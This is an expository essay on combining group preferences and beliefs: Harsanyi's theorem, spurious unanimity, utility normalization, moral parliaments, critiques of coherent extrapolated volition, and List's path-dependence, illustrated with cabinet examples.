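The adviser has to combine what the members want as well as what they believe. The best-known argument about how to combine what people want is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, which *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) summarises. The theorem assumes that every member, and the group too, ranks risky options by expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. It also assumes that the group obeys the Pareto principle from Arrow's theorem, here extended to cover unanimous indifference. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant.

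The reasoning behind the theorem also shows where it needs shared probabilities. If every minister is indifferent between two options, the cabinet must be too, so its utility for an option can depend only on the ministers' expected utilities. Suppose a fair coin toss decides between two policies. Each minister's expected utility for the toss is halfway between that minister's utilities for the two policies, and the same must be true of the cabinet. Only a weighted sum of the ministers' utilities, plus a constant, has this property for every pair of policies. But this assumes that everyone thinks the coin is fair. The argument fails if one minister thinks heads has a probability of 0.9 and another thinks it is 0.1.

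Even with shared probabilities, the theorem doesn't determine how much weight each member should get. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a sum of utilities can't reflect the fairness of a lottery. If two people need the same kidney and would benefit equally, the sum is the same whether we toss a coin for it or just give it to one of them.

When people disagree about probabilities, following a unanimous preference can be a mistake. Suppose two ministers consider a trade deal whose effects depend on whether a neighbouring economy grows.

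| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of growth | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Result if it grows | Gains 1 | Loses 2 |
| Result if it does not grow | Loses 2 | Gains 1 |
| Expected result | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 | 0.1 × (−2) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.7 |

Both approve of the deal. But if the economy grows, A gains 1 and B loses 2, and if it doesn't, B gains 1 and A loses 2. The total is −1 either way, so a group that counts both equally wouldn't find the deal worthwhile at any probability of growth. Unequal weights make it worthwhile only if the group sides almost entirely with one minister. If the group adopts A's probability of 0.9, for example, it approves of the deal only when it gives A's gains and losses at least 71% of the weight.

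Mongin called this spurious unanimity, because the members agree on what to do but have conflicting reasons. His example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a fast-growing neighbour. Some people in the poor country want the bridge because they hope trade will end the old way of life. Others want it because they expect little extra trade and think the old way of life will survive. Mongin argues that an international organisation shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to pay for the bridge. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, mentions another case, in which two sides agree to go to war because both are confident.

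Spurious unanimity is a strong reason not to combine the group's present wishes first. The cabinet's record would show unanimous support for the trade deal and give the adviser no reason to doubt it. Yet if the ministers learned the truth about the neighbour's economy, one of them would withdraw support. Even evidence that favours growth nine to one would be enough to make B withdraw, because it would raise B's probability of growth to 0.5, and B would then expect to lose 0.5 from the deal.

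### Why no rule can respect everyone

A series of impossibility results, starting with one by the economists Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in 1979, suggests that even a cleverer rule could not combine beliefs and wants without this trouble. In Mongin's version, from 1995, each member maximises expected utility using his or her own probabilities, and the group must also maximise expected utility, using probabilities of its own, while respecting unanimous preferences. If the members' beliefs and tastes differ enough, the group can respect unanimous strict preferences only by taking its probabilities or its utilities from a single member. If it must also respect unanimous indifference, and any preference that one member has while the rest are indifferent, it usually has no consistent way to do so.

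Such conflicts aren't rare. Mongin shows that in the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, any two people who assign different probabilities to events and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways will agree spuriously about infinitely many options.

Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, show that spurious agreement can survive even when members don't settle on exact probabilities. Extrapolated ministers who had shared all their evidence, for example, might agree only that the chance of growth is between 0.2 and 0.8. Kurata and Nakamura imagine two politicians, Ann and Bob, who compare a reform with the status quo. In one state of the world the reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70, and in the other it gives Bob 30 and Ann −70. Both politicians think the probability of each state is between 0.2 and 0.8.

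At the most hopeful probability in her range, Ann expects to gain 10 from the reform (0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70), so she won't say that the status quo is at least as good. Neither will Bob. If the group respected their shared doubt, it wouldn't say so either, even though the reform leaves the two of them 40 worse off in total in either state. Kurata and Nakamura prove that a group that always respects shared doubts of this kind must adopt one member's tastes alone, unless the members whose tastes it counts all have the same precise probability.

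The usual solution is to stop treating every unanimous preference as binding. In 2004, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler showed that a group can add up its members' utilities and average their beliefs if it has to respect unanimity only where members agree about the relevant probabilities. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, also required the group to learn from evidence by Bayes' rule. He found that, given continuity and a weak requirement to respect unanimity, the only rules that achieve this are those that add up the members' utilities and pool their beliefs geometrically. A group that averaged beliefs instead could still maximise expected utility at any one time, but it would not update its beliefs on evidence as a single person should.

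Dietrich's result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to treat a group as one rational agent. When new evidence reaches everyone, his rule gives the same answer whether the members update before their views are combined or the group updates afterward. But the rule sometimes overrules a unanimous cabinet, and it would reject the trade deal that both ministers support. Rejecting the deal is sensible, but the decision may be hard to explain to them.

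### Thinking longer about values

Extrapolation is also supposed to change what people want, and Bayes' rule does not cover this. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) models one way such a change might happen, in which a person looks more closely at an option and finds that it contains several. For example, a minister might rate "build a barrier" at 5, then realise that it could mean a low earth bank, worth 8 to her, or a concrete wall, worth 2. She can now choose the bank. On average, such refinement leaves a person better off, because the best version of an option is worth more than a blend of its versions.

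The theorem relies on one valuation throughout. If another minister rates the bank at 2 and the wall at 8, the same refinement creates a new disagreement in the cabinet. London and Mohseni also study conflicts between two parties and find that refinement still helps on average. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange, until they realise that the arborist wants only the seeds and the baker only the rind. When two bargainers care about entirely different parts of what they are dividing, each can get twice as much as before.

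These results favour letting members think, and preferably talk, before anyone combines their views. A new version of relocation that moves only the lowest streets might satisfy two ministers who had wanted different things. But each minister keeps their own utilities throughout, so the results don't show what the two want as a group. The results also assume that people's present valuation of an option equals the one they expect to have after reflection. A government that expects to lose the next election may not meet this condition if it already knows that its successor will value the railways less.

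### What extrapolation starts from

Thomas Cederborg, who writes about what goals an advanced AI should have, thinks the problem is more basic than the order of the steps. In his view, extrapolating a person and extrapolating humanity are different kinds of operation. Both produce an entity that wants things. The first also starts with such an entity, the person, but the second starts with billions of people who disagree, including about how to settle their disagreements. We can treat them as one subject only after choosing a rule for doing so, which makes the rule part of the definition of humanity's volition. We therefore can't find the rule by studying a volition that already exists.

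Cederborg uses this to criticise a common defence of CEV. When someone worries that an AI serving humanity's volition might harm people, defenders may reply that an AI that harmed people would by definition have gone wrong. Cederborg answers with an analogy. Suppose Gregg wants to upload his mind to a computer and doesn't care what happens to his body. An AI that does what Gregg wants might destroy every cell in his body without making a mistake. Similarly, doing what a group wants could be very bad for its members, because the group and its members are different things.

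One critic replied that cells work together to form a person just as people work together to form a group, so the difference between persons and groups may be smaller than Cederborg thinks. He also argued that nobody could extrapolate him in isolation, because he can't know what he wants without deliberating with the people he hopes to live among. They can't know what they want without deliberating with others either, so the calculation grows until it includes everyone on Earth. He added that he valued his cells and would refuse any future that lost the information in them.

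Cederborg accepted that it might be impossible to extrapolate a person without information about other people. But needing this information doesn't turn a person into a group. He also admitted that he had been wrong about how this critic felt about his own cells. He answered that whether someone's cells would survive depends on facts about that person, and that no definition can guarantee their survival in advance.

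Cederborg seems right that a definition can't guarantee good results, but the analogy gives little support to his stronger claim that successfully building any AI of this kind would be extremely bad for individuals. Gregg's cells had no part in deciding what Gregg would want, whereas people can choose a rule for their group that protects each of them, such as by giving everyone a veto over certain harms. The problem he describes also arises to some extent within a single person. Yudkowsky had to choose which part of Fred to side with when he left the murder of Steve out of Fred's volition.

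The distinction is also less sharp for a government than for humanity. A cabinet already has rules for settling disagreements, and a constitution usually includes a procedure for changing its own rules. An extrapolation of the cabinet could therefore start from these existing rules. But people adopted them with limited knowledge, and on reflection the members might want to replace them. If the members disagreed about the replacement, the adviser would face Cederborg's problem again.

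Some people conclude that whoever chooses the rule is just imposing their own values. Arbital discusses a version of this objection and replies that some choices are much less selfish than others. Few people would consider giving everyone an equal say as self-serving as declaring yourself emperor, even though somebody has to make either choice.

### Who counts as a member

Someone has to decide who the members are before their views can be combined. CEV includes all living humans. Arbital considers adding other mammals and gives several reasons against it. One is that if humans would decide on reflection that animals should have a say, their extrapolated wishes can give them one, whereas including animals from the start might make a mistake permanent. Another is that extrapolated animals might want very strange things. But Arbital points out that these two reasons could equally justify extrapolating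 only the people who build the AI and trusting them to care about everyone else.

So Arbital relies on a further, more political reason. Living people, unlike the dead, can object to the project or withdraw their support, and they might all agree on "everyone alive" as a simple boundary. Young children and isolated tribes can't object effectively, but Arbital includes them, partly because they will live in the future that the AI shapes. That reason also applies to people who will be born next year, but the boundary excludes them.

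A commenter on the page doubts that the boundary is as natural as it looks. People could also propose weighting by present influence, including everyone who has ever lived, or including everyone who would have existed in future generations. Equal weights might not prevent a fight over the AI, because they would greatly reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators.

An adviser to a government has a similar choice. It could extrapolate the wishes of ministers, legislators, voters, or everyone who lives in the country, including children and foreign residents. Electoral law determines who may vote, but not whose wishes the adviser should extrapolate. The group can't easily settle this by voting, because a vote on who belongs already requires a list of voters.

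Membership also changes, sometimes because of the group's own decisions. Suppose a town has 100 residents, of whom 55 oppose a new bypass and 45 support it. The town builds houses for 30 newcomers, 25 of whom support the bypass. Supporters now outnumber opponents 70 to 60, although nobody has changed their mind. If the adviser extrapolates only the original residents, the newcomers must live with a decision they had no say in. Including the newcomers makes the town's wish depend on a housing policy that was itself up for decision.

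More time to think makes this harder. We can imagine Fred thinking for thirty years and still being Fred. Thirty years of the British cabinet's own process would span at least six parliaments, and by the end most of the ministers would probably have had no part in the original discussion. The adviser could keep the present ministers in office throughout the imagined process, but no real cabinet works like that. If the adviser lets them change, the answer will partly reflect the views of people whom nobody has elected yet.

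## How are disagreements that survive extrapolation settled?

Suppose an adviser has decided who belongs to a group and has extrapolated what each member would want. If they would all want the same thing, there is no disagreement to settle.

### Would idealised people agree?

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on how the long-term future might go after very advanced AI, sets out the main reasons why people's views might converge. People with very different outlooks already value health, wealth and freedom. Many disagreements that look moral are about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Advanced AI could correct factual mistakes and point out errors of reasoning that people would recognise once they saw them.

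Forethought still concludes that broad convergence is unlikely. Health and wealth help with almost any goal, so people who agree about them may want them for different ends. Once everyone has plenty of both, someone who cares most about pleasure and someone who cares most about satisfied preferences will want quite different lives. Social pressure can also change the views people profess. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after intense pressure from the US government. People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Forethought compares them to walkers who leave the same spot in slightly different directions and are bound to be close after ten metres, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

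Reflection also involves choices that facts don't settle, such as how much weight to give intuitions against simple principles. Two people who became utilitarians could still disagree about which experiences are best. If there are objective moral truths, people might all come to believe them, but Forethought doubts that they would all act on them. For example, someone buying a birthday present for a partner may suspect that years of ethical thought would convince them that the money should go to strangers, and buy the present anyway.

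These arguments are strongest on Forethought's question of whether people would agree closely enough to bring about a nearly ideal future. A cabinet needs much less agreement, since ministers with different ultimate aims can still agree to build a flood barrier. But even complete information may not resolve all their disagreements.

CEV calls for action only where extrapolated wishes agree. Arbital adds that if they agree on nothing, the designers have probably defined extrapolation badly and should reconsider it. But they shouldn't keep trying definitions until one produces agreement, because its flaws may just be better hidden.

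Disagreements about pizza toppings can be left alone because people can choose their own. A cabinet with one flood budget has to settle its disagreements, because doing nothing is also a decision and some ministers will oppose it. Arbital discusses a similar case, in which two people ask for juice and a helper can bring only one kind. The helper should look for a juice they both like. If there isn't one, the helper should find one that one of them likes and the other doesn't much mind, and "flip a coin or something" to decide who wins. For decisions with higher stakes, someone has to specify how to decide who wins.

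### Letting the majority decide

Majority voting treats members equally and doesn't require comparing how strongly different people feel. However, it sometimes produces no winner, and when it does, the winning option can severely harm the minority. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Cederborg imagines a powerful AI that follows the extrapolated wishes of billions of people. If one option would beat every other in a head-to-head vote, the AI chooses it. If 51% of people agree about everything and would mildly prefer that the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible, that option wins every vote by 51 to 49, and the AI has to choose it.

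Cederborg points out that this is not a problem in ordinary politics, where nobody can suddenly start persecuting 49% of a country without effort or risk. A majority that barely cares won't start a civil war over it. An AI that nobody can resist removes this restraint. So majority rule has worked well partly because of things outside the rule, such as courts, and soldiers who might refuse an order.

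Even if few people would want to hurt anyone after reflection, as one may hope, majority rule can treat a minority badly without malice. Forethought notes that a majority could ban something it doesn't especially value but a minority values highly. For example, 51 residents who slightly prefer quiet evenings could vote to ban a festival that is the most important in the religion of the other 49. This can happen because votes, like the comparisons used to train chatbots, don't record how much each person cares.

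### Adding up utilities

Adding up the members' utilities would account for how strongly each member feels. But multiplying all of a person's utilities by ten describes the same preferences, so utilities have no natural unit and the adviser needs a common scale. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020) proposes choosing the scale that gives everyone an "equal say". The paper focuses on a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right, but it presents the methods as suitable for combining different people's preferences too.

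The simplest scale assigns 0 to each person's worst option and 1 to their best. The paper rejects this scale because it favours anyone who sorts options into just two classes. Suppose one minister thinks every policy is either permissible or forbidden, while a colleague's scale runs from nuclear war to lasting prosperity. When they discuss a flood scheme, the first minister may have a whole unit at stake and the second only a thousandth. On such everyday questions, the first minister would outvote hundreds of colleagues like the second.

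The paper's preferred method gives everyone's utilities the same variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The adviser does this by dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The argument for this method is that someone who is indifferent between all the options has no influence on the total, so we can measure a person's say by how far their utilities are from complete indifference. If we use ordinary straight-line distance, people have an equal say when their standard deviations are equal. Other measures of distance support other scales, including the one from 0 to 1.

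Cederborg tests this method with a character called Bob, who finds only one option acceptable and considers the others equally worthless. If there are N equally weighted options, Bob gives his favourite 1 and the rest 0, so his standard deviation is √(N − 1)/N. Dividing by this makes the gap between his favourite and any other option N/√(N − 1), or roughly √N. Ordinary members each think half the options are good (1) and half are bad (0), so their standard deviation is 1/2 and the gap between a good and a bad option is 2, whatever N is.

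| Number of options | Bob's gap | Ordinary member's gap | Ordinary members Bob can outvote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 | 10.05 | 2 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2 | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 500 |

The last column assumes that all the ordinary members think Bob's option is bad and agree on a good alternative. For Bob to outvote eight billion of them, there would have to be about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options to choose from. An AI that could rearrange the world would have far more than that. Cederborg notes that its options include every successor it could build, and that ordinary people would find huge numbers of these nearly as good as the best one. Bob would accept only the exact successor he wants.

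Bob poses little threat to a cabinet with a short list of options. With three options his gap would be 2.1, less than the 2.4 of a colleague who spaced the options evenly. But if Bob wants the barrier and officials list fifty versions of relocation separately, his gap rises to 7.3, although nobody's wishes have changed. The method therefore also needs a rule for counting or weighting options.

When the list of options is long, other members also have a reason to imitate Bob by claiming that they could tolerate only one option. According to the forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, any method of this kind that respects unanimous preferences is, like voting, vulnerable to lying unless it makes one member a dictator. Lies might fool an adviser who relies on what ministers say, though not an AI that could read minds.

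### Bargaining under an imaginary lottery

Members could also bargain. In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a "moral parliament" for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Delegates for each theory negotiate and vote on what the person should do. They have to negotiate as if a lottery would settle the vote, although it won't. Even a small group of delegates has some chance of winning this imaginary lottery, so the others have a reason to offer that group something. Yudkowsky later suggested a similar parliament for CEV, with delegates for people instead of theories.

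This solves the problem of the 51%. If they insisted on hurting the others, they would run a 49% risk of losing everything they wanted, and they don't care enough about hurting them to take that risk. Bargaining also helps people who care about different things. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie cares about recycling and Bob about litter, so he starts recycling and she stops littering. But two people who want to use the same resources to worship different gods have less to offer each other.

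But the lottery gives extra power to people who want to harm others. Cederborg made this argument in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. He imagines a few fanatics who sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst possible punishment. The argument has three steps:

- The fanatics' delegates will vote for the worst punishment unless they get a better offer, because even a few votes have some chance of winning the imaginary lottery.
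- The heretics' delegates dread this punishment so much that they will accept a great deal of harm to remove a small chance of it.
- The fanatics would exchange that small chance for a near-certainty of a lesser punishment, so almost everyone agrees to vote for the lesser one.

The lesser punishment can still be horrific if the AI can find a far worse one. Fanatics who want to do more harm can demand more.

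Yudkowsky accepted the criticism in a note he added to the Arbital page in 2023. He supposes that 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as the others' ideal future is good. If the ideal future is worth 1 to the other 99% and getting nothing is worth 0, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to them. They would be better off letting the 1% have everything, provided they themselves came to no harm. The table shows what happens with less extreme wishes, assuming the future's value to the 99% is proportional to their share of it.

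| What the 1% would do to the others if they won | Value of the lottery to the 99% | Most that the 99% would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them with nothing | 0.99 | 1% of the future |
| Cause harm 10 times as bad as the ideal is good | 0.89 | 11% |
| Cause harm 50 times as bad | 0.49 | 51% |
| Cause harm 100 times as bad | −0.01 | Everything |

Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to use the lottery as a starting point.

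Bostrom's original parliament is much less exposed to this problem because its delegates represent the moral theories that one person takes seriously. Cederborg observes that such delegates would rarely want to hurt one another, but that among billions of people, some will certainly want to hurt others. A method that is reasonable for handling one person's moral doubts can therefore be dangerous for a group.

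Cabinet members can make threats without being fanatics or hating anyone. Forethought gives the example of someone who doesn't care about animals but threatens to mistreat them to extract concessions from someone who does. In a milder version, a small party that can bring down a coalition government has more bargaining power if its partners would do badly in an early election.

Removing the imaginary lottery would take away the fanatics' advantage. But a solid majority would then have no reason to bargain with anyone, which brings back the problem of the 51%.

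### Changes that harm nobody

Another proposal keeps the lottery but lets delegates vote only for Pareto improvements, changes that make someone better off and nobody worse off. The fanatics could no longer vote to punish heretics, since that would make the heretics worse off. Cederborg objects that with billions of people, anything a powerful AI does, including nothing, will make somebody worse off, so the delegates would have no options left to vote on.

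The list of permitted changes shrinks quickly as a group grows. Suppose a reform has one chance in a thousand of harming any particular person, independently of the others. The chance that it harms nobody is 99.7% in a cabinet of three, about 37% in a village of 1,000, and less than 0.01% in a town of 10,000.

Whether doing nothing is ruled out depends on how we define harm. If harm means leaving someone worse off than they would have been without the AI, doing nothing is always allowed. But the rule then gives everyone a veto over every change, which favours people who like things as they are. It also helps people like Bill, another of Cederborg's characters, who believes that everyone else deserves to suffer. If Bill's wishes count in full, curing a stranger's disease makes him worse off, so he can block the cure.

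Governments often deal with such disagreements by compensating the people who lose from a policy. But they don't usually compensate someone for disliking a neighbour's good fortune, because they have already decided that some losses don't count.

### Protecting each member from the others

Cederborg's own remedy, suggested in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, also discounts some wishes. The AI would ignore any preference about a person unless the preference expresses concern for that person's well-being or that person would approve of the AI's considering it. The fanatics' wish to punish heretics would then not count, so they would have nothing to threaten the heretics with.

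The remedy depends on deciding which preferences are about Steve and which express concern for him. This is easy for torture but harder for most government decisions. A plan to relocate a town is about its residents, but also about the taxpayers who would otherwise pay to protect them where they are. An inquisitor may sincerely believe that he punishes heretics for the good of their souls.

Rights over personal matters can also conflict with what everyone wants, as the economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970. In his example, there is one copy of a shocking book. A prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let a less prudish neighbour enjoy it. The neighbour's first choice is for the prude to have to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it. If each decides only whether he himself reads it, the neighbour reads the book, although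 both would prefer the prude to read it. Cederborg's rule would probably let this happen, because it discounts their wishes about each other. Many people would accept that outcome in return for being left alone.

Cederborg goes further and argues that an AI that protects individuals like this can't be doing what the group wants. He imagines that Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to stay that way, while everyone else wants the AI to change him so that he no longer likes it. Nobody holds any view about personal autonomy, and everyone agrees that the group's will is to change Dave. An AI that gives Dave a say over wishes about himself would leave him alone, which goes against the group's will.

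The argument works for the case Cederborg describes, but he has removed the usual reason for leaving Dave alone, which is that people value autonomy, including their own. In real countries, majorities have often supported constitutions that stop later majorities from interfering with individuals. A court that enforces such a limit may block what most people want at the time while upholding a general rule that they or their predecessors chose.

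### Deep Democracy

More recently, *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (John, 2025) proposes aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI) with a process meant to respond to every person's entire set of values without letting any majority or fanatic dominate. John models this process on bargaining theory and quadratic voting rather than on present-day elections. In quadratic voting, people can cast extra votes on an issue, but each one costs more than the last.

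John argues that such a process would prevent both dictatorship and the tyranny of a 51% majority. It would consider both how many people care about something and how much they care, so unusual values would keep some place in the future. It would also hedge against moral error, because the future would not depend entirely on a single moral theory that could turn out to be wrong.

Critics have objected that this describes a good result but no procedure for producing it. One candidate is Nash bargaining, which measures each member's gain over a default outcome that applies if they fail to agree, and picks the option with the highest product of gains. It doesn't need a common scale for members' utilities, since multiplying one member's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten and leaves the winner the same. But the choice of default can decide the result.

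Suppose a finance minister and a housing minister are choosing between a barrier and relocation. If talks fail, the default could be to leave the town as it is or to abandon it. Abandoning it would be 20 units worse than the present for the finance minister and 1 unit worse for the housing minister.

| Default if talks fail | Gains from barrier (finance, housing) | Product | Gains from relocation (finance, housing) | Product | Choice |
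|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the town as it is | 6, 3 | 18 | 3, 5 | 15 | Barrier |
| Abandon the town | 26, 4 | 104 | 23, 6 | 138 | Relocation |

The finance minister prefers the barrier, but she loses it when the default becomes much worse for her, because she then has more to lose from a breakdown. If the default were a lottery that the fanatics might win, they would have an advantage because they would have less to lose from a breakdown than everyone else. A process that responds to all of everyone's values presumably has to respond to the fanatics' hatred too. John could exclude such wishes, but the process would then respond to only some of people's values.

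Another objection is that trade already lets people get more of what they care about most, so it might be better to redistribute wealth and let them trade. This may work well for many private goods, but it works less well for a flood barrier, which protects every house behind it, including those whose owners refused to pay.

### Disagreement about the rule

Members who disagree about what to do may also disagree about how to settle their disagreement. The 51% would like majority rule, Bob would like equal variances, and the fanatics would like the lottery. They could vote on which rule to use, but they might also disagree about the rule for that vote.

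When members disagree about which voting rule to use, the result may depend on the rule they already have. Suppose 60 members out of 100 want decisions to need a simple majority, and 40 want them to need two-thirds. If the group already uses simple majorities, it will vote 60 to 40 to keep them. If it already requires two-thirds, 60 votes aren't enough to change the rule, so it will stay. Neither result shows which rule the members would choose without one already in place.

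Arbital suggests that people may be able to agree on a method before they know what it will produce, just as two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can agree to let experiments decide. This is a good argument for extrapolating everyone's wishes instead of only one side's, but a weaker argument for the rule that combines them. Experiments can settle the scientists' disagreement because an electron has a definite mass, whatever they believe. Members of a religious minority can often predict that majority rule will go against them, and they have no similar reason to think its answer is correct.

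A government is easier to extrapolate than humanity because it can start from its constitution's rule for settling disagreements. Most citizens never agreed to that rule, and ministers may dislike parts of it, but both groups generally know whose votes count and how many votes a decision needs. Many constitutions also protect individuals and let courts decide what those protections cover.

The advantage is limited, because a constitution has rules for counting the votes of people in office but not for combining the wishes they would have after years of imaginary reflection. An adviser who applied a legislature's majority rule to those wishes would leave out the elections, delays and public protests that normally restrain majorities. The constitution's rules may also stop people from changing them, even if people would reject those rules on reflection. In the United States, for example, three-quarters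 of the states must approve a constitutional amendment, so the thirteen smallest states, which have less than 5% of the population, can block a change that the rest of the country wants.

If extrapolated Americans would abolish that requirement but couldn't get thirty-eight states to agree, an adviser would have to choose between their wishes and their law. Following the law would at least produce a decision the government had the authority to carry out, whereas nobody has the authority to carry out a decision for humanity.

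## Why can the order of discussion change what a group concludes?

Constitutions usually fix how many votes a decision needs, but they often let a cabinet choose which question to take first. The same ministers, with the same views and information, can reach opposite decisions if they take their questions in a different order, in which case their conclusion is path-dependent.

List developed a model of how this happens, which he circulated as a working paper in 2002 and published in 2004. The model applies to any person or group that considers connected claims one at a time.

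- The agent's initial disposition on a claim is the verdict it would give if it considered that claim alone. For a cabinet, this can simply be the majority's view.
- The decision path is the order in which the agent considers the claims.
- Under the rule of "priority to the past", earlier decisions bind later ones. If they already imply a verdict on the next claim, the agent accepts that verdict. Otherwise it follows its initial disposition.

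An agent that follows this rule never contradicts itself, because it never accepts a claim that conflicts with those it has already accepted. List thinks the rule suits courts that follow precedent, and governments that would lose credibility or a lot of money by reversing a decision. The path can also follow importance instead of time, with the most important claims first.

### The same cabinet, three conclusions

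In the flood-barrier cabinet, one majority thinks the flood risk is high (P), another thinks a barrier would work (Q), and a third opposes the proposal to build it (R). All the ministers agree that they should build exactly when P and Q are both true, so we can treat the cabinet as having already accepted that test.

Suppose they consider P, then Q, then R. They accept P and Q by two votes to one. Together these imply that they should build, so they do, although two of the three ministers are against it. If they consider R first, they decide not to build. If P comes next, they accept that the risk is high and must conclude that a barrier wouldn't work. If Q comes next, they accept that a barrier would work and must conclude that the risk isn't high.

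The group can discuss the three questions in six orders, but its conclusions depend only on which question comes last. The first two decisions always follow the majority, and together they determine the third.

| Last question | Decisions already made | Forced conclusion | Minister who held exactly these views |
|---|---|---|---|
| R: should we build? | High risk, barrier would work | Build | Finance |
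| Q: would a barrier work? | High risk, don't build | It wouldn't work | Environment |
| P: is the risk high? | Barrier would work, don't build | The risk isn't high | Housing |

So whoever sets the agenda is choosing which minister's opinions will become the cabinet's. Letting later decisions override earlier ones wouldn't solve this, because the majority would get its way on the last question and the cabinet would have to give up an earlier decision.

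List gives the example of a government that first commits itself to low taxes. It resembles Pettit's political party, but List also reverses the order of the votes. Three members are considering more spending on education, health and defence. They agree that they can afford any two increases without raising taxes, but not all three. Each member wants a different pair of increases, and nobody wants higher taxes. If they vote on taxes first, they unanimously reject a rise. They then approve more money for education and health, and have to refuse it for defence, although two of them want it. If they vote on taxes last, they approve all three increases by two votes to one and must then accept a tax rise that they all oppose.

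### When it happens

List distinguishes weak from strong path-dependence. Path-dependence is weak if two orders of discussion would lead the agent to accept different sets of claims. A weak case is also strong if the agent would accept some claim under one order and its denial under another.

His first result establishes exactly when each occurs. Strong path-dependence occurs if and only if the claims the agent is disposed to accept can't all be true together. In that case, even the largest consistent set of these claims leaves at least one out, and the omitted claim must conflict with the set, or it would belong to it. An agent that considers the omitted claim first accepts it, but an agent that starts with the set has to reject it. If the claims are consistent, path-dependence can only be weak, and it occurs if and only if they imply a claim the agent isn't disposed to accept.

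As an example of the weak form, suppose a cabinet of nine accepts a claim only if more than two-thirds of its members (at least seven) do. Five ministers accept both that the flood risk is high and that a barrier would work. Two accept only that the risk is high, and two accept only that a barrier would work. Each premise has seven supporters, but only five ministers support building and four oppose it. If the cabinet considers building first, it reaches no verdict. If it considers building last, it has already accepted both premises, so it builds. These outcomes differ but don't contradict each other.

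The second result concerns groups. Suppose the agenda contains at least two separate claims and their conjunction, as the cabinet's does, and the group forms its disposition on every claim by the same rule, looking only at who accepts that claim. List proved that no such rule can always do all of the following:

- allow members to hold any complete and consistent combination of views
- count every member equally
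- produce a verdict on every claim
- give the same result whatever the order.

With three ministers and majority voting, the order of discussion matters only when the majorities contradict one another. But no rule of this kind can guarantee that order will never matter.

### Agendas and dishonest votes

Path-dependence also exposes a group to two kinds of manipulation. In one, someone who controls the agenda and knows the members' views can pick an order that leads to the verdict they want. In List's government, a minister who wants more defence spending would want taxes discussed last, and one who opposes it would want them discussed first.

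The other kind, dishonest voting, works even if nobody can change the order. Suppose the government takes taxes first, then education, health and defence. The third member wants more money for both health and defence, but cares most about defence. If she votes against the health increase, it fails, and the government can afford the defence increase. List proved that a single member can't gain from a dishonest vote when the order makes no difference. His proof assumes that extra support never counts against a claim, and that members prefer one result to another only if it is closer to their own views on at least one claim. The converse doesn't hold, because the order can matter even in a group where no single member's vote would change anything.

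Publishing a fixed agenda well in advance is the obvious way to stop a chairman from manipulating the order of discussion. But members can then see which early votes will bind them later, which makes it easier to plan a dishonest one. Grofman thinks such worries are overblown. He argues that politicians don't usually find it in their interest to misrepresent what they want, and that tactical voting isn't lying in the ordinary sense. The second point seems right when a member votes to spend less on hospitals, since he isn't asserting anything. It is less convincing when a minister votes that the flood risk is low but believes it is high, because an adviser may later read that vote as a belief.

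### Ways of making the order irrelevant

List considers three ways out, and each gives up one of the conditions in his second result.

A group can leave some claims undecided and accept only those with unanimous or supermajority support. Requiring unanimity makes the order irrelevant, but it lets any member block any claim. Requiring a high enough supermajority rules out strong path-dependence but not the weak form, as in the cabinet of nine. A group can also let one consistent person decide everything, which makes the order irrelevant because nobody else's views count.

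The remaining way to stop order from affecting the conclusion depends on members disagreeing only in certain patterns. Sometimes members can be arranged in a line so that, on every claim, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it, which keeps the majority's verdicts consistent. List proved that in such cases majority voting is the only rule that counts members equally, decides every claim that isn't tied, and gives the same result in any order. He suggests that members might reach a "structural agreement", in which they all see the dispute as running from, say, most liberal to most conservative, and differ only about where they stand. A group could also produce this pattern by forbidding some combinations of views, which List calls the coercive solution. An adviser needs to know which of the two has happened before treating a group's consistency as reassuring.

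Sometimes the subject seems to require a particular order. For example, most people would settle whether a barrier works before deciding whether to build it. List accepts that an uncontroversial order stops anyone from manipulating the agenda. But members could still gain by voting dishonestly, and if another order would have led to a different conclusion, the group needs a reason for the order it used.

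### Votes between options

The cabinet also had to choose between a barrier, relocation and compensation. Majorities preferred the barrier to relocation, relocation to compensation, and compensation to the barrier. If the cabinet votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the option left out of the first vote always wins. For example, if the barrier faces relocation first, the barrier wins and then loses to compensation. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore get any of the three.

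Plott (1973), in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*, gave several sets of axioms for choices that don't have this defect. If we divide a list of options into parts, choose from each part, and then choose among the winners, the result should be the same however we divided the list. Choosing by a single ranking of the options ensures this, but other rules can too. Suppose the cabinet eliminates an option only when every minister prefers the same alternative to it. The way we divide the list then makes no difference, but all three options survive, so the cabinet still hasn't decided what to do about the town. Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, point out that if we treat "the barrier is better than relocation" as a claim, Plott's problem becomes a special case of List's.

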